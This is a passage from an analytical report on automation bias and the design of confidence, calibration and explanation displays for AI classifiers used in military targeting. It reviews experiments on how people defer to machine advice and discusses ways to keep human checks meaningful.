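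Fewer errors can get through with a more accurate classifier, even if its analyst catches a smaller share of them. Suppose one classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels and its analyst catches 60% of them, while a better one makes ten errors and its analyst catches only 20%. Forty errors get past the first analyst and eight get past the second. This advantage can disappear when conditions change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable medical system that meets an unfamiliar case and continues confidently to a wrong answer, which a busy clinician doesn't question. If the better classifier moves to a new region and makes 100 errors there, an analyst who still catches 20% will let 80 through, twice the 40 that got through with the poorer classifier.

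### Nine thousand people and an enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Each person first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Ten harder rounds followed, in which some of the aircraft's features were obscured and the respondent had seven or ten seconds to answer. The respondent answered, received a recommendation, and could then change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and a sentence described it either as having undergone extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them. In one of the nine conditions,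 respondents received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers set at random whether a recommendation was right, so every adviser was right about half the time, whatever its description.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser had been extensively tested. The human was the most influential of the extensively tested advisers, but when advisers were still in training, respondents switched more often for the algorithm than for the human.

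Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's tendency to switch their answers on an algorithm's advice rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated that the switching rate was 20% at the bottom, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it. The pattern is plausible, but its upper end depends on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that could run to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

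Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because a change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong. In an appendix analysis that separates the two, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased among people who had done badly in practice. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, although people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

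### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias and aversion only in rounds with AI advice, and only in the easier ones, where a respondent could check the advice against the picture.

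| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, model estimate for rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed the answer, from the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed the answer, from the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
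| The same, when the adviser had extensive testing | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates, one about half as high as the other, and don't explain the difference. The summary tables cover all rounds with advice. The comparison of switching rates by the AI's stated testing uses the lower set, which appears in the text, so it shouldn't be compared with the 14%.

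On either basis, the cadets switched less than the public and followed wrong advice less than half as often. This difference is statistically significant and is based on 20 errors by cadets and 143 by the public.

The 718 "rejections" of right advice that Kahn and colleagues report probably include rounds in which the respondent already had the right answer, the adviser agreed, and the respondent had nothing to change. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 they count. About half of those rounds had right advice, so 718 real rejections would mean that people refused nine corrections in ten, which is unlikely. If the count does include rounds with nothing to change, the 45% figure (718 of 1,592) isn't a rate of algorithm aversion. The cadets probably had more right answers to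 begin with, so they would have refused fewer real corrections than the public did. Kahn and colleagues instead read the figures as evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice without becoming any readier to take good advice.

Their historical example of aversion, the Vincennes, is weak too, since Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a good habit for an officer, provided that the statement about testing is true and applies to the conditions at hand. In the experiment the habit did not help, since both sorts of adviser were right half the time. A console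 label reading "extensively tested" could influence an officer just as strongly when the tests took place over a desert and the drone is over a forest.

### Whether skill explains the cadets' results

The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. People who have just learned that they do poorly at a task have more reason to defer to an adviser than people who do it well. In the nine-country survey, too, people with no correct practice answers changed their answers on more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score.

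This probably accounts for only part of the gap. In that survey, each additional correct answer in the practice rounds was associated with about 1.1 percentage points less switching on AI advice. The cadets got 1.25 more of the five rounds right, which would predict a difference of about 1.4 points, but the gap in the summary tables is nine points. Kahn and colleagues also found that the cadets followed wrong advice less often after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But five rounds measure skill only crudely, so adjusting for practice scores removes only some of its influence.

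The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because the pictures stayed the same and, in their view, the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But people's expectations of an AI adviser may have changed, and they concede that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. The public also came from nine countries and was mostly female, while the cadets were at one American institution and mostly male. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, for a small course bonus.

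The cadets in the study followed wrong advice less often, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training was the reason. A better test would train half of a new class before the aircraft task and the other half after it.

### Advice from a machine that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder situation, in which nobody could check the advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Over twelve rounds, the robot disagreed at random half the time, and participants never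 learned whether they had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The first experiment used 135 students and either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. The second used 423 American adults online and three virtual robots, ranging from a talkative humanoid to a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

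| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, the machine's advice was random, and when it disagreed with people, they ended up less accurate than a coin flip. The machine's appearance made little difference. The physical robot had no more influence than the projection, and people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when the plain machine disagreed, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. These rates aren't directly comparable with the far lower switching rates in the aircraft studies, which also include rounds in which the adviser agreed.

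Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the results show how readily people defer to a machine with no track record. It is less clear whether this is automation bias in the strict sense. The photograph no longer showed its symbol, so the only evidence against the robot was the participants' memory, and they rated their confidence in it at about 55 out of 100. They also had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. Someone who is right 70% of the time should expect a partner who is right 90% of the time to disagree in about four rounds out of twelve. The robot disagreed in six, and a partner who is right 90% of the time would disagree at least that often about one time in five.

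Participants were somewhat selective about when they changed their answers. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement were more confident at first than those who gave way (66 versus 49 out of 100 in the first experiment), and people were more willing to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. This would be somewhat reassuring if it holds outside the simulation, but in the simulation firing had no real consequences and the enemy couldn't fire back.

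### What changes outside the laboratory

The participants in these three experiments had no commander waiting for an answer, no radio traffic and no missile coming towards them, and the cadets were students rather than trained operators. The stress of combat might make people rely more on the machine or hold more firmly to their own first idea. The mistaken reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending show that operators can also have fixed ideas of their own, which is different from automation bias or algorithm aversion.

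The advice was also far worse than an armed force would knowingly accept. An adviser that is right half the time in a two-way choice gives no useful information, so people who changed their answers to follow it were gambling. With an adviser right 90% of the time, the same willingness to switch would usually improve the result. The percentages can't be applied to a real system, and none of the experiments ran long enough for people to get used to a good machine and stop checking it.

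Operators' trust also depends on what the machine is judging. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with an ethical conflict, found that participants often distrusted a robot's moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one in the robot group described following the advice blindly. These are statements about trust, whereas Holbrook and colleagues counted decisions, and people may defer more than they say. But it would make sense to trust a machine more on what an object is than on whether to attack it. A screen that combines both judgments in one red symbol makes it hard for an operator to accept the identification while questioning the recommendation to attack.

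### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

In all three experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, but Maven's yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks. This probably makes the human check less valuable, because the earlier rise from 28% to 88% correct flags depended on the analyst's errors being independent of the classifier's.

Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's label also creates a record of what the analyst thought unaided. If the analyst answered "bus" with high confidence and changed to "launcher" after seeing the label, a supervisor can see the change and ask about it. The supervisor can't make this comparison when the analyst's only input is clicking "accept".

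But committing to an answer first doesn't always stop people from deferring to the machine. All of Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. None of the three studies varied the order, so they can't show how much worse people would have done with the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues propose giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

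These measures suit some jobs better than others. When an analyst has hours to review a file on a target list, the interface could show the unmarked image, record the analyst's answer and confidence, and only then reveal the classifier's label. If the two disagree, a second analyst who has seen neither answer could review the image. This wouldn't work for searching hours of drone video, because the classifier is used there to spare people from looking at every frame. A unit could instead hide the classifier's boxes on a small sample of the footage and compare what analysts find with what the classifier marked. A ship's crew with a minute to identify a missile has no time for either check and needs the warning at once.

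Advice on request also has a weakness. The operators who most need it may be too confident to ask, and those who never ask won't see alerts about things they missed.

### Defaults and the effort of disagreeing

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which people and a software agent labelled targets together, one version of the agent reported what it "thinks" a target should be. Another reported that it had marked the target and needed the person's consent. People distrusted the first version most. The study suggests that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why, while they may take an existing mark at face value. The two versions also gave the agent different degrees of autonomy, so the wording may not have caused the distrust. If it did, the first version could be the safer one, because neither version explained its labels and asking why was the right response.

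A designer has to choose one default for the label and another for the weapon. The label can stay "unknown" until a person confirms it, so that a guess never becomes an identification just because an analyst didn't respond. For a planned strike, the natural default is no strike. Air defence is harder because a ship may be hit while it waits for consent. If a crew chooses a mode that fires unless someone objects, the console has to keep that choice visible. The director who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 wasn't thinking about the system's mode, which fired by default.

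The effort needed to disagree can undo a good default. Suppose that, for the 68 flags of which 49 were wrong, accepting a flag takes two seconds and rejecting one opens a form that takes 40. An analyst who judges every flag correctly spends about 33 minutes at the keyboard, while one who accepts them all spends just over two. Rejecting the wrong flags adds about half an hour of work, which gives analysts a reason to accept them even though the armed force never told them to.

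The obvious remedy is to let analysts accept or reject the machine's classification with a single keystroke, and to ask for reasons later or only on a sample. Requiring a reason for every acceptance as well as every rejection would treat the two equally, but analysts with a long list would soon be pasting in the same sentence. More consequential decisions might reasonably take more effort. Marking a flagged object for another look should be the easiest action on the screen, and confirming it as a target could take an extra step, such as ticking the features that the analyst can see in the image.

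Repetition can also pressure operators to agree with the machine. Holbrook's robot restated its disagreement just before the decision to fire if the participant hadn't changed their mind, and could say "Thank you for changing your mind" if they had. A military alert that returns each time an operator dismisses it exerts similar pressure. The software could instead record the rejection once and raise the matter again only when new evidence arrives.

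None of these three experiments measured the effect of defaults or keystrokes, so the case for these choices rests mostly on arithmetic and common sense. According to the prescribing study, the interventions tested so far, including ones that focused on verification, had little success. Warnings did somewhat better in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where telling people about an AI's errors in medical tasks reduced how much they adopted its biases. An operator can act on such a warning only if the job allows enough time to check the label.

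## Showing how sure the classifier is

A classifier can print a percentage beside each label, such as "hostile 97%". People can take this number to mean at least four different things, and the correct figure may be 97% for one meaning and 32% for another.

### Four meanings of one percentage

Suppose engineers train and test a classifier on images of vehicles, half of them hostile. An armed force then uses the classifier in an area where about 5% of vehicles are hostile. The classifier labels one vehicle "hostile" and displays a confidence of 97%.

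| What a reader may take the number to mean | Where the figure comes from | Figure in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's raw score | A formula in the network's last step | 97% |
| How often labels with this score are right | Test images with known answers | 90% |
| The chance that this vehicle is hostile | The test result, combined with the share of hostile vehicles in this area | 32% |
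| The chance that a strike is justified | A person's judgement of the law, the military purpose and the likely harm | None |

The raw score usually comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a number *z* for each type it was trained to recognize, and softmax turns the number for type *i* into *e*^(*z*_i) / Σ_j *e*^(*z*_j). The results are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the label is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues therefore call them "pseudoprobabilities" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025).

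Softmax also discards the overall level of the outputs. Outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for launcher, tanker and bus give the launcher 94%. Outputs of 1, −2 and −3 also give it 94%, because softmax uses only the differences between outputs. The lower outputs may be a sign that the image resembles nothing in the training set, but the analyst sees the same percentage. And if the network has outputs for only these three types, softmax divides 100% among them even when the object is a tractor.

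Testing can't produce the last figure in the table, because a label doesn't determine whether an attack would be lawful. A designer can reduce the confusion by showing what the number refers to ("type: launcher") and keeping the number away from the button that approves a strike.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the labels to which it gives a score of 90%, about 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort *n* test labels into bins by score and calculate

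ECE = Σ_m (|*B*_m| / *n*) × |acc(*B*_m) − conf(*B*_m)|

where |*B*_m| is the number of labels in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels have an average score of 95% but only 85% of them are right, while the other 400 average 70% and 65% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that gave every vehicle in the half-hostile test set a 50% chance of being hostile would have an error of zero, but it couldn't tell hostile vehicles from the others. The average can also hide faults that cancel out. If labels with a score of 80% are always right for tanks but right only 60% of the time for buses, and the two are equally common, the 80% bin looks perfectly calibrated.

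Engineers can often repair calibration without retraining the network. They take images the network hasn't seen, compare its scores with the right answers, and fit a curve that converts each raw score into a measured accuracy. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did this for a network that forecasts rain. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, so the percentages matched the results much more closely, but the forecasts' accuracy stayed at just under 80%. The repair lasts only while new images resemble those used to fit the curve. When they don't, the gap between the scores and actual accuracy can become large, as it did for the missile-recognition program in the 2021 test.

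### From the score to the chance that this object is hostile

After such a repair, the classifier in the example reports 90% instead of 97%. This figure still depends on half of all vehicles being hostile, as in training. At even starting odds, 90% means the evidence in the image favours "hostile" by 9 to 1. In an area where 5% of vehicles are hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance (9/28) that the vehicle is hostile.

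For a calibrated score *s*, a training share *t* and a local base rate *b*, the corrected chance is

*sb*/*t* ÷ [*sb*/*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *t*)]

| Hostile share in the area | Chance hostile at a score of 60% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 7% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% | 50% |

The correction works only if hostile and harmless vehicles look the same as they did in testing. It also requires measuring the local base rate. If analysts have checked 200 vehicles in the area and found ten hostile, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. The chance that this vehicle is hostile is then between about 22% and 47%. The 200 must be a fair sample of all vehicles in the area. If analysts checked only those that the classifier had flagged, they would overestimate the base rate, and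 the correction would count the classifier's evidence twice.

A display could convey this in three short lines:

- The image favours hostile over harmless by 9 to 1.
- About 1 vehicle in 20 here is hostile (10 of 200 checked since Monday).
- About 1 in 3 vehicles like this one is hostile (range 1 in 5 to 1 in 2).

Software that updates the figure with every video frame can overstate the chance by treating each frame as fresh evidence. Frames taken a second apart show the same truck from the same angle, so whatever misled the classifier in one will probably mislead it in the others. If the software treated a second frame with the same score as independent evidence, the chance would rise from 32% to 81%, and a third would take it to 97%.

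### What people do with the figure

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out soon enough whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people moving dots in different colours, then an AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The dot counts were equal, so people could judge the AI only by its confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they learned whether the AI had been right. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

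For one group, the experimenters reversed the scale, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. This group's average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members still scored no better than 60% in the last 20 rounds. People began by assuming that a higher number meant a better answer, and many never stopped assuming it.

The experiment supports tolerating a consistently overconfident AI where feedback is quick. Feedback in targeting is rarely quick, and an analyst may never learn whether the truck was a launcher. The AI's scores in the experiment also separated its right and wrong answers so cleanly that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A real classifier's scores for right and wrong answers overlap more, and an update can change what the scores mean after the analyst has learned to interpret them.

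Calibrated percentages don't automatically change decisions either. Nizri and colleagues had 150 American online workers imagine planning outdoor activities using one of five versions of a rain forecast, with 30 people per version. Calibration alone was not enough to bring their decisions into line with the predictions. The match improved when the researchers also exaggerated the calibrated figures, to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Their formula shows a true 80% as about 94%. People reported similar levels of trust in all five versions.

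A targeting display shouldn't use this correction. Analysts could agree more closely with a forecast without making better decisions, and they would discount the inflated number if they learned the real success rate. An inquiry into a mistaken strike would also find that the log contained a percentage the display's designers knew was false.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system does little to help the operator judge a particular label. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right on about 76% of earlier questions. They scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI was equally accurate on these questions, they would have scored about 76% by accepting every answer.

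Experienced pilots performed better when they could see a decision aid's confidence change. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls from icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

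That last result depended on the pilots being able to see from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response was working, while they could still change it. A drone crew can likewise reverse a decision to stop watching a truck, but it cannot reverse a strike. A falling confidence figure is therefore most useful before anyone releases a weapon, as a reason to look again.

### Numbers, words, blurred icons and "unknown"

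A crisp red icon looks more certain than the "60%" beside it. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tried showing the uncertainty in the icon itself, by degrading it or blending the hostile and friendly symbols. People could sort and rank these icons by how uncertain they looked. In a second study, participants identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly, using degraded icons alone, degraded icons with probabilities, or clear icons with probabilities. Those who saw only degraded icons did better than the other groups on some measures and equally well on the rest.

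*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports an experiment in which 24 people used a rifle-mounted identification aid in simulated combat. The aid works like IFF, with a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet, and can only report "unknown" if no reply comes back. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. The result is similar to that of the West Point cadets, who gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, but in the rifle study the stated reliability was true.

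An explicit "unknown" therefore needs some indication of what it usually turns out to be. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed this reliability information as either a pie chart or a random mesh (a speckled pattern), placed either within the identity symbol or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. When they saw only brief still scenes, the mesh was better only at the lower reliability levels.

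More recent work with soldiers is less encouraging. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested 36 active-duty American soldiers in a virtual street, where a figure walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. They had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friend or enemy. A plain box surrounded the figure, and in two of the three conditions a simulated threat estimate appeared above the box, as a bar or as a row of ten dots. Eight full dots meant an estimated chance of about 80% that the figure was an enemy.

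Neither version clearly improved accuracy overall. When the camouflage was unmistakable but the figure started far away, soldiers who saw only the box were cautious about calling it an enemy, and an estimated 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 33% with the dots. Errors among "friendly" answers hardly changed (38% and 37%), so the soldiers became less cautious without becoming more accurate. The estimates are rough because only 29 soldiers remained in the analysis, and the likely ranges for 18% and 33% overlap. For the bar, the published error rate is 39%, but its published interval runs from 1% to 22%, so at least one of these must be a mistake.

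The simulated estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, and improved as the figure approached. Gardony and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that soldiers trust the display more when the target is hard to see. If so, the soldiers relied more on the estimate when it was least accurate. A designer could hide the estimate until it stabilizes, or show "too far to judge".

The classifier's confidence has to be visible without effort, whatever format a designer chooses. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing uncertainty about automatically recognised targets on a tactical map. Users had better situational awareness with labels that were always visible than with dots that revealed the probability when the cursor passed over them. The sample was small. Permanent labels on 150 contacts would also recreate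 the clutter of a crowded radar screen, so designers could limit them to contacts that someone has nominated as targets.

Words take less space than numbers but need a fixed scale. US intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55–80% and "unlikely" for 20–45%. The vehicle with the raw score of 97% is "unlikely" to be hostile on that scale. An analyst who saw only the raw score would probably have written "almost certain".

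A single percentage, word or blurred icon can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. The combined figure may be 50% when one sensor strongly supports "hostile" and another strongly supports "friendly", or when no sensor has a useful view. *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes an aircraft display that divides the evidence into belief, disbelief and ignorance. It also shows each sensor's assessment separately, so a pilot can see that one sensor supports "neutral" although the overall answer is "enemy". The pilot would then know whether to question a sensor or point it somewhere else. The paper reports no experiment on the design, and three quantities for each of several sensors are a lot to read in a cockpit.

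### Letting confidence decide what people check

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose using the confidence score to control how many steps people verify. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets in a short time, more than analysts can inspect one by one.

Their controller uses the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a knob. It rates each as low, moderate or high, and nine rules assign each combination a level of human involvement. When both are low, people verify every step. When both are high, software carries out every step before the final approval, which a person always gives. At the level in between, a person steps in only if the classification or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

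The categories overlap, an approach called fuzzy logic, so a small change in the score doesn't cause a sudden change in supervision. In the worked example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply with equal weight. The controller counts minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. If the rules called for minimum, moderate, moderate and maximum involvement, the average would be 0.5, which means moderate involvement, as does anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

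Sending doubtful labels to people first is sensible, but the remaining labels are safe only if confidence falls when the classifier is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues treat the softmax score as the probability that the target is there. They acknowledge that classifiers are likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as partly hidden targets in winter after training on exposed ones in summer, but their controller doesn't check for such images. If the program in the 2021 test had given every label 90% confidence, a controller set for a tolerant commander would have let all of them skip the first inspection, even though about three in four were wrong.

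The table illustrates the problem for a unit that sends an analyst the 300 labels with the lowest confidence scores out of 1,000. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong labels among the 300 that the analyst checks | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong labels among the 700 that skip the check | 20 | 300 |

The analyst has the same amount of work in both cases and finds only slightly more errors in the second, so the change could easily go unnoticed. A random check of 50 of the confident labels would reveal the change, because it would find one or two errors in familiar conditions and about 21 in the new ones. Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to search some of the raw imagery without cues, but their purpose is to find targets that the classifier missed.

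One problem with the knob is that it combines the risk of acting too late with the risk of hitting the wrong object. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun has good reason to accept more of both risks, but one who is merely short of time may turn the knob up without knowing how many wrong labels will get through. Marking the knob with that number, measured in the current area, would make the choice clearer. The design would also allow the local base rate as a third input.

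The person who gives final approval is a safeguard, but under minimum involvement they are the first person to look at the target. By then, software has detected it, chosen the weapon and assessed the danger to others. Nobody has tested whether this person would catch more or fewer errors than an analyst who looks at the target at the start. The paper suggests experiments as future work.

### Prediction sets and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

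A classifier can also list every label that it can't reasonably exclude. Conformal prediction builds such a list, called a prediction set, with a guarantee about how often it will contain the right label. In the usual method, as Hullman and colleagues explain it, engineers run the classifier on *n* labelled images that it hasn't seen and record, for each, one minus the score of the right label. They sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *α* is the error rate they will accept. For 99 images and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th value. If it is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label that scores at least 0.15. Scores of 60% for launcher, 25% for tanker, 10% for bus and 5% for car would give "launcher or tanker".

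The set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time if the new image is exchangeable with the 99, meaning roughly that it could have come from the same batch in any order. This holds even if the classifier's scores aren't calibrated, which is an advantage over a bare percentage. The set also gives the analyst a short list of alternatives to rule out.

But the guarantee is an average over many images. If launchers make up 5% of vehicles, the sets could contain the right label for 92% of other vehicles and only 52% of launchers and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate each type separately, but they need enough labelled examples of every type. A set also doesn't show which of its members is more likely. A cautious user could reasonably choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set for a planned target is "launcher or bus", this means holding fire. If the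 set for an object approaching a ship is "missile or friendly jet", both firing and holding fire could be deadly, and the set doesn't help the crew choose.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label everyday images with no advice, the classifier's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set. People given sets were less accurate on ordinary images than those given the top one or top ten answers, but more accurate on images degraded with effects such as blur, snow and frost. Sets can also become too long to use. With 1,000 possible labels, about 5% of the ordinary images produced sets of more than 60 labels. A military classifier with ten vehicle types would avoid that extreme, but a set of eight types would take longer to read than "unknown" and be no more useful.

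The sets remained fairly reliable on those degraded images, mostly by growing longer, but they can fail badly after other changes. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used data from before and during the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to build sets for eight supply-chain tasks, aiming for 90% of sets to contain the right answer. On later data, the share that did ranged from 12% to 100%. In the tasks with the worst failures, the models became more certain while they were wrong, whereas a confidence-triggered controller relies on the opposite. The study used tables of business records and a different kind of model, so its percentages don't carry over to drone video, but it shows that a model can confidently produce a short set that leaves out the right answer.

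Prediction sets can be corrected for particular kinds of change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists methods for a changed base rate, and for changed images when engineers know how much more or less common each kind of image has become. An armed force entering a new region seldom knows this. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) adjusts the threshold using unlabelled images from the new setting, and assumes a limit on how far appearances have changed. This method recovers some of the lost coverage on standard test images but makes the sets larger. If the kind of change is unknown, the remaining option is to label some images from the new area.

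Detectors of unfamiliar inputs address the failure more directly. They compare a new image with the training images, or check the network's outputs before softmax hides how low they are, and raise an alert when the result passes a threshold. This can catch the tractor that the network would otherwise classify as a launcher. It is less likely to catch a bus that closely resembles the launchers in the training images. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer unfamiliar objects but raises more false alarms.

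An alert also doesn't show whether the classifier is failing. In Lee's study, standard tests detected a change in all eight tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage, and the size of the detected change was almost no help in predicting the size of the loss. A force that moves from desert to forest could get an alert on nearly every image, and its analysts would soon ignore the alerts. The first alerts are still worth acting on, for example by suspending any rule that lets confident labels skip inspection. The rule could stay suspended until analysts have checked a random sample from the forest and measured how many labels are right.

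## Explanations and assistants that answer in words

A warning that an image is unfamiliar gives an analyst a reason to doubt the classifier's label, but little help in deciding whether the truck in the image is a launcher. An explanation is supposed to help by showing what the label is based on. Targeting displays can offer four main kinds of explanation, some of which are only loosely connected to what the classifier computed.

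| Explanation | What the analyst sees | Relation to the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | The parts of the picture that most affected the label | Partial: where the network found something, but not what it found |
| List of contributing features | How much each input, such as speed or altitude, raised or lowered the score | Usually an approximation that software calculates afterwards |
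| Similar past cases | Labelled images that resemble this one | Depends on whether the software and the network judge resemblance in the same way |
| Links to the evidence | The original image, report or sensor record | None, but the analyst can check the label independently |

Highlighted regions usually appear as a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map. A map that highlights the back of a truck could mean that the network detected launch tubes or that it mistook a load of pipes for them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, makes this point about saliency maps in general.

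Many feature lists come from a method called LIME, which Puscas describes. The software changes the input slightly, records how the classifier's score changes, and repeats this many times. It then fits a simple formula to the results. For an aircraft, the formula might add up weighted terms for speed, altitude and a missing IFF reply. The weights serve as the explanation, but they describe the classifier's behaviour only for inputs close to this one, and Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) call this kind of explanation entirely faithful, but warn that the detail can overwhelm a reader.

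Engineers can test a feature list by removing the features it names. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, replace the top *k* features with values drawn from the training data, measure the average drop in the classifier's score, and average the drops for *k* from 1 to 5:

*F* = (1/5) Σ_k [*p*(*x*) − average *p*(*x* with the top *k* features replaced)]

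If a score of 94% falls to 80%, 65%, 50%, 40% and 35% as the software replaces more features, *F* is 40 percentage points. A list of irrelevant features would have an *F* near zero.

### When an explanation can expose an error

The usual argument for explanations is that an operator who sees bad reasons will reject the label. This works only if the explanation is faithful and looks different when the label is wrong, and if the operator has time to read it.

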